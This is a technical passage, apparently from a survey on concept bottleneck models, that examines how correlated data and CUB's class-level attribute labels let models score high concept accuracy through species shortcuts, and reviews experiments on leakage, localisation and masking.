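Holding out combinations makes the factors dependent on each other. In the *c* = 1 split of Shapes3D, no training image with a reserved object colour has a reserved floor colour, although 17% of the other training images do. Correlated sampling creates this kind of dependence deliberately, with adjustable strength, and makes some combinations rare instead of removing them.

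Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, drew the values $v_1$ and $v_2$ of two factors with probability

$$p(v_1, v_2) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(v_1 - \alpha v_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here α adjusts for the different ranges of the factors, and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. If the factors are object size and orientation in Shapes3D, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then α = 1. With σ = 0.2, a pair of values that differ by 0.2 is 61% as likely as a pair of equal values, and a pair that differ by 0.5 is only 4% as likely. The largest object almost never appears with the lowest orientation value. As σ grows, the factors approach independence.

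### A mixture that passes for two concepts

A small example shows why correlation is a problem. Each object is red or blue, and large or small. An imaginary model gives each object a single score, equal to how many of the properties "red" and "large" it has.

| Object | Score | Correlated sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| large, red | 2 | 475 | 250 |
| large, blue | 1 | 25 | 250 |
| small, red | 1 | 25 | 250 |
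| small, blue | 0 | 475 | 250 |

A classifier can label objects that score 0 as "small and blue" and those that score higher as "large and red". In the correlated sample, it gets the colour right for all the large red and small blue objects and for the 25 small red ones, which is 975 out of 1,000, or 97.5%. Its accuracy on size is also 97.5%, although the model cannot distinguish a large blue object from a small red one. In the balanced sample, both accuracies fall to 75%. On large blue and small red objects alone, both are 50%, and the classifier never gets both colour and size right for the same object.

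For two factors with equal variance and correlation ρ, the best linear prediction of either from their sum has

$$R^2 = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

The correlation in the first sample is 0.9, which gives an R² of 0.95 for both factors. Without correlation it would be 0.5.

Methods that encourage independent units can make matters worse. If two factors have the same variance, their sum and difference are uncorrelated:

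$$\operatorname{Cov}(v_1 + v_2,\; v_1 - v_2) = \operatorname{Var}(v_1) - \operatorname{Var}(v_2) = 0$$

Locatello and colleagues proved that images alone are not enough to identify the true factors, even when these are independent. Here the factors are correlated, so a penalty on dependence favours units that encode their sum and difference over units that encode the factors themselves.

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models and found that the learned representations reflected the correlations in the data, with correlated factors entangled in the same units. As remedies, they describe weak supervision during training, which uses pairs of related images instead of full labels, and correcting a trained model with a small number of labels.

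The second remedy needs few labels because it has little to learn. If one unit contains the sum *s* and another the difference *d*, then

$$v_1 = \frac{s + d}{2}, \qquad v_2 = \frac{s - d}{2}$$

and a regression has to estimate only a few weights. But it can recover the factors only if the network kept the difference. The imaginary model above kept only the sum, and no number of labels would let a classifier separate colour from size using its score. The labelled images must also include some of the rare combinations. A random 100 images from the correlated sample would contain about five.

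A CBM has labels throughout training, but how much they help depends on the same rare images. A "red" score that tracked the mixture of colour and size would be wrong in only 25 of the 1,000 correlated pictures, so the concept loss would do little to make the network separate the two, and nothing if the rare combinations were missing altogether.

### A robot that cannot reach every combination

The correlations described so far are artificial. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) wanted a dataset whose correlations arise from the scene itself, because they regarded correlation as a key feature of real data that existing datasets lacked. The images in their paper, *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, show a robot finger with three joints beside a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. The seven factors are the angles of the three joints and the cube's position (in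 two directions), rotation and colour.

The fingertip can collide with the floor or the cube, so some joint angles rule out others. The listed values allow 2.9 billion combinations, of which about 1.5 billion are physically possible. The dataset contains one million simulated images of possible scenes and 1,809 labelled photographs of a real robot. Unlike the combinations that Almudévar and colleagues deleted from Shapes3D, the ones excluded here are physically impossible.

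Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 β-VAEs, some on single images and some on pairs that differed in exactly one factor. Only training on pairs produced high disentanglement, and 29% of those models had a DCI score above 0.99. When the researchers varied one unit of a well-disentangled model and kept the others fixed, the fingertip sometimes passed through the cube or the floor, so the model had separated the factors well enough to generate physically impossible scenes. This is evidence that suitable supervision can overcome a natural correlation, though the researchers needed control over the simulator to make the training pairs.

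They also trained predictors on the representations using some cube colours and tested them on others. More disentangled representations gave smaller errors if the encoder had trained on all those colours. The advantage was weaker when the colours were new to the encoder too, and minor at best on the real photographs. Disentanglement therefore helped predictors use what the encoder had already learned, but helped the encoder much less with unfamiliar images.

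### What a random split leaves untested

In a full grid, every image is a unique combination of factor values, so even a random split tests new combinations, though they closely resemble those in the training set. Each Shapes3D image has 51 neighbours that differ from it in a single factor. If 80% of the images are randomly assigned to the training set, it will contain an average of about 41 of those neighbours. A network can then do well by recognising familiar groups of properties, so a perfect score does not show that it recognises each property separately.

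A random split exposes the simple mixture of colour and size because all four kinds of object are equally common. But it cannot show whether the same training method would have separated colour from size if particular colours had usually occurred with particular sizes. The grid's balance makes that separation easier to learn, and photographs are not balanced in this way.

Random validation images are also a poor guide to which version of a network to keep. Camposampiero and colleagues used them to choose a checkpoint from each training run of the two-factor experiment. On held-out combinations, the chosen checkpoints scored on average 9.3 percentage points lower than the best checkpoint from the same run. Choosing by accuracy on one unseen combination left a gap of 10.0 points, so a single held-out combination is not enough to identify the checkpoints that will do well on the others.

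## CUB: bird attributes marked by crowd workers

CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) consists of photographs, so its combinations of colours and shapes are those of real birds, whereas the makers of a grid dataset choose which properties occur together. Most results for concept models on CUB use a simplified version of the crowd workers' labels, in which every bird of a species has the same attributes, and this changes what a high concept accuracy means.

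### The photographs and their labels

The dataset contains 11,788 images of 200 bird species, most with 60 images each. Wah, Branson and colleagues describe it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They found the photographs through Flickr's image search and had several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, check each one. They wanted to study recognition within a single category, where two classes can look nearly identical. In 2011, one of their baselines named the species correctly in only 10.3% of uncropped test images, and another reached 17.3% when given the true location of every body part.

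Every image has a bounding box around the bird and the positions of 15 body parts, such as the beak, the crown and the left wing. Five workers located each part, and the dataset gives the median of their answers and whether the part is visible.

The attributes come from 28 questions about the bird, with options taken from an online tool for identifying species. The question about belly colour, for example, has 15 options. Each option counts as a separate yes-or-no attribute, which makes 312 attributes per image and about 3.7 million labels in total.

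Only one worker answered these questions for each image, and the workers were not bird experts. They also rated their certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). Each label takes up one line, which gives the image, the attribute, a 0 or 1, the certainty and the seconds the worker spent, according to the dataset's README, which shiyegao reproduces in *cub200* on GitHub. Wah and colleagues warned that attributes and part locations are more prone to error and more subjective than species names.

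Caltech also warns on the dataset's web page that some of the images appear in ImageNet. Koh and colleagues, like many others, started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so its pretraining data may have included some of the test photographs.

### From 312 attributes to 112

Koh and colleagues considered the image-level labels too noisy to use directly, so they replaced them with class-level labels chosen by majority vote. If workers marked black wings for more than half of the crows in the data, every crow gets the label "black wings".

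Voting is very effective against random mistakes. If each of 60 workers had an independent 80% chance of being right, about 48 votes would be correct, with a standard deviation of about 3, so a wrong majority would be almost impossible. But voting can't represent an attribute that differs between birds of the same species.

The red-winged blackbird is a good example, because the males are black and the females are a streaky brown. The counts below are invented.

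| Photographs | Number | Worker marks "black wings" | Worker marks "brown wings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males, wings visible | 38 | yes | no |
| Females, wings visible | 14 | no | yes |
| Wings hidden | 8 | no | no |
| Share of "yes" votes | | 63% | 23% |
| Class-level label for all 60 | | present | absent |

After the vote, all 14 females are labelled as having black wings and not brown ones. The eight birds with hidden wings are also labelled as having black wings, which is probably correct for the males among them, but nobody could tell from the photographs.

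Voting can also erase an attribute that nearly everyone saw. Koh and colleagues mention that some workers might call a belly red while others call it rufous, a reddish brown. If 45% choose red and 40% choose rufous, neither colour wins a majority, so the species is recorded with no belly colour even though 85% of the workers saw a reddish one.

Finally, Koh and colleagues kept only the attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote, which left 112 of the 312. PyTorch Concepts, a software library for concept models, lists these by name in *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*. The list includes "black wings" and "brown wings", so both of the blackbird's labels remain.

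All 28 questions keep at least one option, and 82 of the 112 attributes are colours, nearly all of them brown, grey, yellow, black, white or buff. Blue remains only for the forehead and the crown. All 16 red attributes are gone, so a model trained on this list has no attribute for a cardinal's red plumage or the red-winged blackbird's red patch. It would have to identify a cardinal from other properties, such as the shape of its bill and the absence of the listed colours. The curved bill is missing too, although *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* uses "curved beak" as its example of a concept.

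### Naming the species is enough

The processed labels amount to a table with 200 rows and 112 columns. If $s(y)$ is the row for species $y$, the concept labels of every image of that species are

$$c = s(y), \qquad \text{so} \qquad H(C \mid Y) = 0$$

The species determines all 112 concepts, so a model that classifies the species correctly can get every concept right by copying that species' row, without detecting any of the concepts in the image. The audit's term for this is the lookup solution. It would not work on the full Shapes3D grid, where a cube can have any colour.

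The lookup also does well when the model sometimes gets the species wrong. Suppose it misnames a fraction *e* of the birds, and the wrong species differs from the right one in *d* of the 112 attributes on average. Its concept error is then

$$\text{concept error} = e \times \frac{d}{112}$$

The ordinary network of Koh and colleagues misclassified 17.5% of the test birds. If *d* were 15, adding a lookup table to this network would give a concept error of 2.3%, compared with 3.1% for their jointly trained CBM and 9% for linear probes on the ordinary network. The lookup would do better than the CBM for any *d* below about 20, which is plausible because networks tend to confuse similar birds. An ordinary classifier trained without concept labels might therefore, with a lookup table, predict concepts better than a concept model.

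No two species have the same row in the table, so a row of attributes also identifies the species. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, a logistic regression given the true class-level labels identified the species correctly every time. The concepts therefore look complete, but this is partly because the vote gives every bird exactly the typical attributes of its species. A few differences between two similar species are then enough to separate them perfectly.

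A photo of a crow with white wings could test whether a model detects wing color from the image or infers it from the species. But CUB's class-level labels would still list the wings as black, so a model that correctly predicted white would be scored as wrong.

Interventions on CUB have a related problem. Koh and colleagues simulated a human expert by replacing predicted concepts with class-level labels, one group of related attributes at a time. When a part was hidden, they set its attributes to 0 to avoid using information a person could not get from the image. But for a visible wing, the "correction" is the species' typical colour. In the invented example, it would relabel a brown female's wings as black. A person looking at the picture would instead correct black to brown, and would have to know the species already to give the class-level answer. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their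 results are optimistic because they assume that experts make no errors and that all birds of a species are identical.

None of this proves that trained networks use the lookup. Two results that might seem to settle the matter do not.

*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* reports that concept models failed to learn the CUB concepts, with 15 or more wrong concept predictions on about half of the test images. The paper suggests that ambiguous and incorrect labels are the cause, but Koh and colleagues' joint model made only about 3.5 mistakes per image on the same kind of labels, so the labels can't be the whole explanation. One difference is that Koh and colleagues trained the entire network on birds, while the other experiment kept its pretrained image encoder frozen. A frozen encoder may be worse at detecting wing colours, or worse at telling species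 apart and so less able to infer a bird's attributes from its species.

In the second experiment, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. During training, each species had its own kind of background. For example, all robins might appear against the sky. The researchers then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds and the joint CBM 48%, while the CBM's concept error was only 7%. They explain that several species share each concept, so a concept appears on many backgrounds in training. The ten-species rule guarantees this. The low concept error does not establish that the CBM recognized the attributes of birds it misclassified. If all the concept errors fell on those birds, each would have about 16 wrong attributes, and a lookup that confused moderately similar species would produce the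 same figure.

### How far the two sets of labels agree

The audit compared the class-level labels with the original image-level ones for the same 112 attributes. The two sets matched on about 82% of the image–attribute pairs, so an average photograph has about 20 class-level labels that differ from those given by the person who looked at it.

Careless guesses by uncertain workers explain little of this. When the researchers kept only labels with the highest certainty, agreement rose to just 84%, although this removed nearly half of the pairs. They give three causes for the disagreement:

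- A bird's pose, an obstacle or low resolution can hide an attribute that is typical of the species. This is especially common for wings and tails.
- The majority vote removes differences within a species, such as those between the sexes.
- The workers made mistakes. One marked body and tail attributes in a photograph that shows only the head.

The class-level vote corrects many of the workers' mistakes in the image-level labels, but it also introduces errors wherever an individual bird differs from the majority of its class.

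In 64–65% of the disagreements, the worker marked the attribute as present but the class-level label is "absent", as with the brown wings of the female blackbirds, so hidden parts do not explain most of the disagreements. The audit attributes this pattern to the 50% threshold, which removes any attribute visible in only a minority of a species' images. Split votes between similar colours would have the same effect. This share grows as the required certainty rises, as one would expect, because the filter removes the hidden parts first.

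An agreement of 82% is also less impressive than it sounds, because most attributes are absent from most birds and two sets of labels can agree on many absences by chance. Koh and colleagues put the average ratio of present to absent labels at about 1 to 9, which would make one class-level label in ten "present". An average of ratios can understate the true share, so the table also shows the result for one in five. Both columns pool all attributes and are calculated from the 82% agreement and the direction of the disagreements.

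| | One in ten present | One in five present |
|---|---|---|
| Present in both sets of labels | 3.6% | 13.6% |
| Present in the class-level labels only | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Present in the image-level labels only | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Class-level "present" labels confirmed by the worker | 36% | 68% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78% | 65% |

In the first case, the worker who saw the image would have confirmed barely a third of the attributes that a model must report as present, and even in the second, only about two thirds.

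The researchers also tested models on the set of labels they had not been trained on. The CBM and CEM trained on image-level labels agreed with 84% of the class-level labels and 80% of new image-level labels. The researchers take these results as evidence that the two sets are substantially consistent and that image-level training can recover the class-level attributes. That may be true, but the figures are weak support because the share of "present" labels is about five percentage points higher in the image-level set. A model that always answered "absent" would therefore also score about five points higher on the class-level labels.

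Concept accuracies of 95% or more are common on CUB, but a model whose predictions exactly matched what the workers saw would score only 82% against the class-level labels. According to the audit, a model can score far above 82% only by using cues to the species to predict typical attributes that the image does not show.

The argument depends on the workers being reliable, but the same paper lists their mistakes as a cause of disagreement. Where a worker was wrong and the vote was right, a good detector would match the class-level label from the image. If worker mistakes accounted for a third of the disagreements, such a detector could reach 88%. For it to reach 97%, mistakes would have to account for five-sixths of them, leaving very little for hidden parts and differences within species. The exact limit is therefore uncertain, but near-perfect concept accuracy on CUB is a reason for suspicion.

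### What the attributes alone can predict

CUB has no rule from which to calculate a concepts-only limit, so the researchers estimated it by training classifiers on the workers' own labels. They excluded the class-level labels because a classifier could use them to look up the class.

They tried logistic regression, a small neural network with two hidden layers, and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The neural network did best, naming the species correctly for 37.5% of the test birds. This is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing but far below the 70% or more commonly reported for CBMs and CEMs. Using only the most certain labels lowered the result to about 25%, because too much information was lost.

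The same 112 attributes therefore give an accuracy of 100% when every bird has the typical attributes of its species, and 37.5% when the labels describe individual photographs. A small calculation shows how such a large drop can arise. CUB contains 21 species of sparrow. Suppose that each of the 20 others differs from the true species in its own set of five attributes, and that a worker's label departs from the typical one 18% of the time, independently for each attribute. A classifier that picks the best-matching species will prefer a particular wrong sparrow if at least three of its five attributes are off:

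$$\binom{5}{3}(0.18)^3(0.82)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.18)^4(0.82) + (0.18)^5 \approx 0.044$$

The chance of avoiding all 20 wrong sparrows is $(1 - 0.044)^{20}$, or about 41%. This is close to 37.5% only by coincidence, since real errors are not independent and many species are easier to identify than sparrows. But the example shows that a modest error rate per attribute is enough to make similar species hard to separate.

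The audit treats 37.5% as the centre of a reference band, not a ceiling. A network that looks at the photograph may judge an attribute better than the single worker did, and may also detect differences of degree that a yes-or-no label discards. For example, two sparrow species might both be labelled as having a brown back, although one is consistently darker. Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 would be legitimate visual evidence about the back and would help separate the species.

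The classifiers also had only about 24 training images per species, so their accuracy may be below the true limit. A CBM with 45% accuracy is therefore not necessarily using anything improper. At 70%, the gap is harder to explain by the shortage of training images, and finding its cause requires testing the CBM itself, for example with probes or by covering parts of the bird.

### Improving the labels or tolerating their errors

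CUB includes an alternative to the majority vote, a file listing the percentage of the time that people thought each attribute was present in each species. The imaginary blackbirds would have 63% for black wings and 23% for brown ones. These percentages show that the species varies, but every blackbird still gets the same two numbers, so a model could look them up just as easily.

Labels for individual images avoid the lookup and can also record uncertainty. In 2023, Collins and colleagues collected soft labels for CUB, which record how sure a person is about an attribute rather than a plain yes or no. The audit uses a simpler method when it trains on the original image-level labels, multiplying each label's contribution to the training loss by 0.1, 0.4, 0.75 or 1, depending on the worker's certainty. A guess about a hidden tail then counts a tenth as much as a confident answer about the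 head. This weighting can't correct answers that were confident but wrong.

Other researchers keep the labels and change the training. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studies how to measure and reduce the impact of noisy annotations. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the images in CUB and AwA2 may not match their concept labels, and criticizes the usual training loss, binary cross-entropy, for treating every label as correct.

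The effect of that assumption is easy to calculate. If a model gives a concept the probability *p* and the label is *c*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - c$$

Wrong labels have the most influence on a detector that classifies the wings correctly. Suppose a good wing detector gives a male blackbird a probability of 0.95 for black wings and a female 0.05, but both have the class-level label 1. The gradient is −0.05 for the male and −0.95 for the female, so one female pushes the detector toward "black" as strongly as 19 males do.

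The 2025 paper replaces this loss with one that treats the labels as preferences and doesn't assume they are correct. The paper mathematically compares the gradients from noisy labels with those from ideal ones and concludes that the new loss resists noise better than binary cross-entropy.

Such methods are best suited to errors that follow no pattern. If workers mislabelled wings at random, a network could fit their mistakes only by memorising individual photographs, and a loss that gave less weight to surprising labels would help. The errors created by the vote follow a pattern, because every female blackbird has the same wrong label. A network can fit these labels by recognising the species, after which they are no longer surprising. A more tolerant loss may weaken the pressure to learn this shortcut, but the shortcut remains in the data.

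Asking several workers about each image would address the problem more directly. With one worker per photograph, nobody can tell whether a "brown wings" label on a blackbird is a mistake or a correct description of a female. If five workers had answered, as five did for the part locations, four or five votes for brown would indicate a real difference between birds, and a single vote would probably be an error. Labelling even a few thousand photographs this way would show how much of the 18% disagreement comes from the workers and how much from the vote.

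## Tracing where accuracy on CUB comes from

The workers' labels for the 112 attributes are enough to identify only about 37.5% of CUB's test birds, while concept models commonly exceed 70%. The extra accuracy may arise because the label predictor uses information missing from the concept scores, or because the scores contain information about the species that doesn't come from the named attributes. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* tests both explanations. It does not treat all of the extra accuracy as a fault, since some leakage can be useful when the concept list is incomplete.

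### Three gaps

The researchers trained CBMs and CEMs with the same type of image encoder, once on class-level labels and once on image-level labels. They then froze each model and trained linear probes to predict the species from different parts of the model. One probe received the 112 concept scores, and another received the same scores rounded to 0 or 1. For the CEM, a third probe received the concept vectors, which have 16 numbers per concept, or 1,792 in total.

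Comparing these probes with the model's own ("native") accuracy gives three gaps:

$$\text{bypass gap} = \text{native accuracy} - \text{accuracy from scores}$$

$$\text{encoding gap} = \text{accuracy from scores} - \text{accuracy from rounded scores}$$

$$\text{embedding gap} = \text{accuracy from vectors} - \text{accuracy from scores}$$

A positive bypass gap suggests that the label predictor uses information the scores lack. The encoding gap measures how much the exact values reveal about the species beyond a yes or no for each concept. The embedding gap measures how much more the vectors reveal than the scores. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

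| Labels | Model | Native | Scores | Rounded scores | Vectors | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-level | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16.3 |
| | CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |
| Class-level | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| | CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |

With image-level labels, the CEM classifies 67.5% of the birds correctly, but a linear probe on its concept scores reaches only 52.2%. A linear probe on the vectors reaches 68.6%, so the vectors contain the information missing from the scores, and a linear probe can match the model's accuracy when it has that information. A person who inspected only the CEM's scores would not see everything behind its predictions.

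The CBM's bypass gaps of 1.0 and 3.6 points can't come from a bypass, because its label predictor receives only the concept scores. As a possible explanation, the researchers point out that this predictor was trained together with the encoder, while the probe was trained afterwards on frozen scores. The CBM's gaps therefore give an idea of how large a gap the method can produce without a bypass. By that standard, the CEM's 15.3 points are strong evidence of a bypass, while its 7.2 points with class-level labels are weaker evidence.

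Rounding concept scores to zero or one reduces accuracy considerably with image-level labels. Some of the lost information may be legitimate, such as a lower score for a wing that is hard to see. With class-level labels, rounding makes almost no difference, because a species' row of zeros and ones is enough to identify it. A hard bottleneck therefore does not prevent the lookup solution.

The researchers also compared the CEM's rounded predictions with the rows of all 200 species. The closest row differed from the predictions in 3.9 attributes on average and belonged to the right species for 70.5% of the birds. The CEM's concept accuracy of 94.9% implies that its predictions differ from the correct row in about six attributes, whereas a worker's labels for one photograph differ from it in about 20. The predictions therefore describe a typical member of a species much more closely than the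 workers' labels do. A lookup would produce this pattern, but training on class-level labels encourages it whatever method the model uses.

### Limiting the model to small patches

Information about the species can also enter the concept scores. To find out how, the researchers built a model with interchangeable parts and compared two kinds of encoder. One was a ResNet-50, in which each position in the final feature map can depend on most or all of the image. The other was a BagNet, a similar network in which each position depends only on a small square patch.

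For each concept *i*, the model computes a vector $z_i(u,v)$ at every position and compares its direction with a learned concept vector $p_i$. The concept score is the best match:

$$s_i(x) = \max_{u,v}\;\cos\big(z_i(u,v),\,p_i\big)$$

With BagNet-33, each score comes from one patch of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a 224 by 224 image. The researchers trained the encoders on class-level concept labels alone, then trained a linear probe to predict the species from the scores.

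| Encoder | Patch width in pixels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no limit | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The researchers conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50's scores comes from outside a local patch. The encoder learned this information without being trained on species names, but class-level concept labels encode the species name, so training on them can have much the same effect.

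Part of the decline occurs because a patch nine pixels wide is too small to show the shape of a beak or the pattern of a wing, so the model also loses legitimate evidence. If one label in five were "present", a model could get 80% concept accuracy by always answering "absent", and BagNet-9's accuracy is lower than that. Its scores still rank images with an attribute above images without it more often than chance.

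BagNets may also differ from a ResNet-50 in more than patch size, and the researchers did not test every combination of settings. They therefore present the results as evidence about how species information gets into the scores, not as an exact breakdown of a CBM's accuracy.

They also point out that BagNet-33's 42.8% is close to the 37.5% obtained from the workers' labels. However, two sets of scores can identify the species equally well without containing the same information. The 37.5% came from image-level labels, and BagNet-33 reaches only 25.2% when it trains on those labels.

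Two other suspected sources of species information have less support. One is the use of a single representation for all concepts. The researchers expected this to cause problems, but it reduced the accuracy recovered from the scores, from 72.1% to 64.7% for the ResNet-50 and from 42.8% to 20.6% for BagNet-33. Concept accuracy also fell. They explain that sharing works badly with scores that depend only on direction, because a single vector can't point towards several concept vectors at once.

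The other suspected source is the length of the feature vectors. In a separate experiment with an ordinary CBM, removing the effect of length reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, which the researchers take as evidence that length carries species information. But the ResNet-50 in the patch test also used only the vectors' direction, and 72.1% of the birds could still be identified from its scores. The CBM's drop in accuracy may therefore be due more to its shared features than to the loss of information that only length can carry.

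### The effect of training on the species label

When the researchers trained BagNet-33 on the species label as well as the concepts, the accuracy of predicting species from its concept scores rose from 42.8% to 55.0%, but its concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. This happened even though each score still came from a small patch of the image.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) had found a similar effect on the knee X-rays used by Koh and colleagues. They trained CBMs to predict the arthritis grade from only one of the ten clinical concepts. For comparison, they gave a label predictor the true value of the same concept.

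When the grade was predicted from the true value of a single concept, the root-mean-square error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint CBM's score for a single concept gave a lower error in every case, 0.44 to 0.50, which is close to the 0.42 it achieved with all ten. Each score evidently contained much more information about the grade than the concept it was named after did. An independently trained CBM, whose encoder never learned from the grades, had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, similar to those with the true values.

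### Where the evidence is in the picture

Training the encoder without the task label does not ensure that a concept score depends on the right part of the image. For CUB, Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences a score. In their examples, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, under both joint and independent training. They cautioned that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to concept models.

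Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the problem across the dataset using Grad-CAM++, which produces a heat map of the regions that contribute most to a prediction. They placed a 90-pixel square around the map's peak and checked whether it contained the position of the named part. For ordinary CBMs with eight different encoders, the square contained the part in only 11.7% to 26.2% of cases. If the images were 224 pixels wide, a square centred at random would succeed up to 16% of the time, so the lowest scores would be no better than chance.

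Huang and colleagues' remedy bases each concept on learned vectors that represent parts of a bird. Additional training terms keep the network's internal map aligned with the image and encourage concepts about the same part to use the same region. This raised the scores to between 42.4% and 70.5% without using part locations in training. Species accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly, so better grounding need not make a model less accurate. Concept accuracy fell substantially when the relevant parts were blanked out, as expected if the model relied on them. However, a position on a deep network's map can contain information from elsewhere in the image, so a peak in the right place is not conclusive evidence of grounding.

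BagNet-33 avoids this ambiguity because each score comes from a known patch. In the audit, the researchers measured how often the centre of that patch was within about 34 pixels of the named part. They counted only cases where the attribute was present, the part was visible and the model predicted the attribute.

| Part named by the concept | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on image-level labels |
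|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model often predicts attributes of the wings, body and tail from the head. All birds of a species have the same labels, so any patch that identifies the species is evidence for all of that species' attributes, and the head is often the most distinctive part. For example, a model can correctly predict "black wings" after recognising a blackbird's head.

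A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image. With class-level labels, the scores for tails and legs are therefore lower than expected from a randomly chosen patch, and with image-level labels they are still close to that level. Small patches prevent the model from combining distant parts of the bird into one score, but they don't make it choose the right part.

Image-level labels weaken the preference for the head but do not remove it. Another test used pairs of attributes with the same description but different locations, such as a black wing and a black tail. By chance, the patch would be closer to the named part than to the other part in 50% of cases. It was closer in 56.9% of cases with image-level labels and 51.9% with class-level labels, so even the better model often failed to distinguish the two locations.

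### Hiding the named part

Researchers can test any concept model, even one without a usable map, by hiding part of the bird. If a "tail colour" score depends on the tail, hiding the tail should change the score much more than hiding the head would.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) covered parts of the CUB birds with black masks. The audit blurred the parts instead and measured how far the concept scores fell. The table shows the average changes.

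| Source | Model | Named part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raman and colleagues | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Audit | CEM | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| | BagNet-33 | 0.437 | 0.284 |

A label-free CBM gets its concepts from pretrained models instead of human labels, and ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. In every model except BagNet-33, hiding the named part had almost the same effect as hiding an unrelated one. The two CEM results are very similar, even though the researchers hid the parts in different ways.

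The raw numbers for the CEM and BagNet-33 are not comparable, because the CEM's scores are probabilities from 0 to 1 and BagNet-33's run from −1 to 1. The encoders, image cropping and tested attributes also differed. A small change in probability can also reflect a large change in evidence. A fall of 0.034, from 0.990 to 0.956, reduces the odds from 99:1 to about 22:1. This doesn't explain why an unrelated part mattered almost as much as the named one.

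Blurring the named part also changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, although the concept score hardly moved. This fits the bypass gap, since the vectors can change even when the scores do not. Someone looking only at the scores would find little explanation for the new prediction.

Blurring strongly affected BagNet-33's scores, but mostly for concepts about the head. Scores for head concepts fell by 0.755 when the head was blurred, while scores for other concepts fell by only 0.135 when their own parts were blurred.

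A model's insensitivity to a hidden part comes partly from training on class-level labels, which list a species' typical tail colour even when the tail is out of sight. Raman and colleagues likewise suggest that hidden parts in CUB lead models to infer a tail's colour from the rest of the bird.

Class-level attribute labels can't be the only cause, because label-free CBMs do not use them. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested such models in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* by setting the pixels of the relevant part to zero, and found that the concept scores kept 87% to 90% of their value.

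Jeon and colleagues propose giving each concept a learned image pattern. They use CLIP to compare small patches with the concept's description, then train the concept predictor to rely on the matching regions. This improved localization while species accuracy remained comparable. *SL-CBM* has a similar aim and builds localization maps for concepts and classes into the model.

Models can use irrelevant regions even when this brings no advantage. Raman and colleagues made simple images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions, where the shape at one position gave no information about the shapes at the others. The networks learned every concept perfectly. But when the researchers searched for the most disruptive changes to pixels outside the relevant position, the concept predictions shifted by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks.

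In these experiments, network depth mattered more than the size of the region the convolutional layers covered, but depth did not have the same effect in fully connected networks. Raman and colleagues measured how far deliberately chosen changes could push a score, while the patch test measures how much information the scores contain about the species. The two results seem to conflict but can both be true, because a network can be vulnerable to such changes without having learned a useful shortcut.

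Raman and colleagues recommend training data with many combinations of concepts, which made predictions more consistent in their tests. CUB provides few, because its class-level labels contain only 200 combinations of the 112 attributes. They also recommend models with richer concept representations, such as CEMs. Their CUB results only weakly support this, because a score that barely responds to an irrelevant part is no better grounded if it also barely responds to the relevant one.

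### Birds with one attribute changed

A model can correctly name the colour of a hidden tail by recognising the species, but that answer is wrong if the tail's colour has been changed. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,400 generated pictures of birds that each have one attribute their species normally lacks, such as a cardinal with a needle-shaped beak. These pictures test models on new combinations of familiar properties, as held-out combinations do on Shapes3D.

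An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures at once from the same random noise, one of the altered jay and one of a bird that is easier to draw with a yellow crown. In the early steps, their method averaged the generator's predictions for the two pictures wherever they were similar, and gradually let the pictures develop separately. The researchers then discarded the second picture, which had helped introduce the yellow crown into the first.

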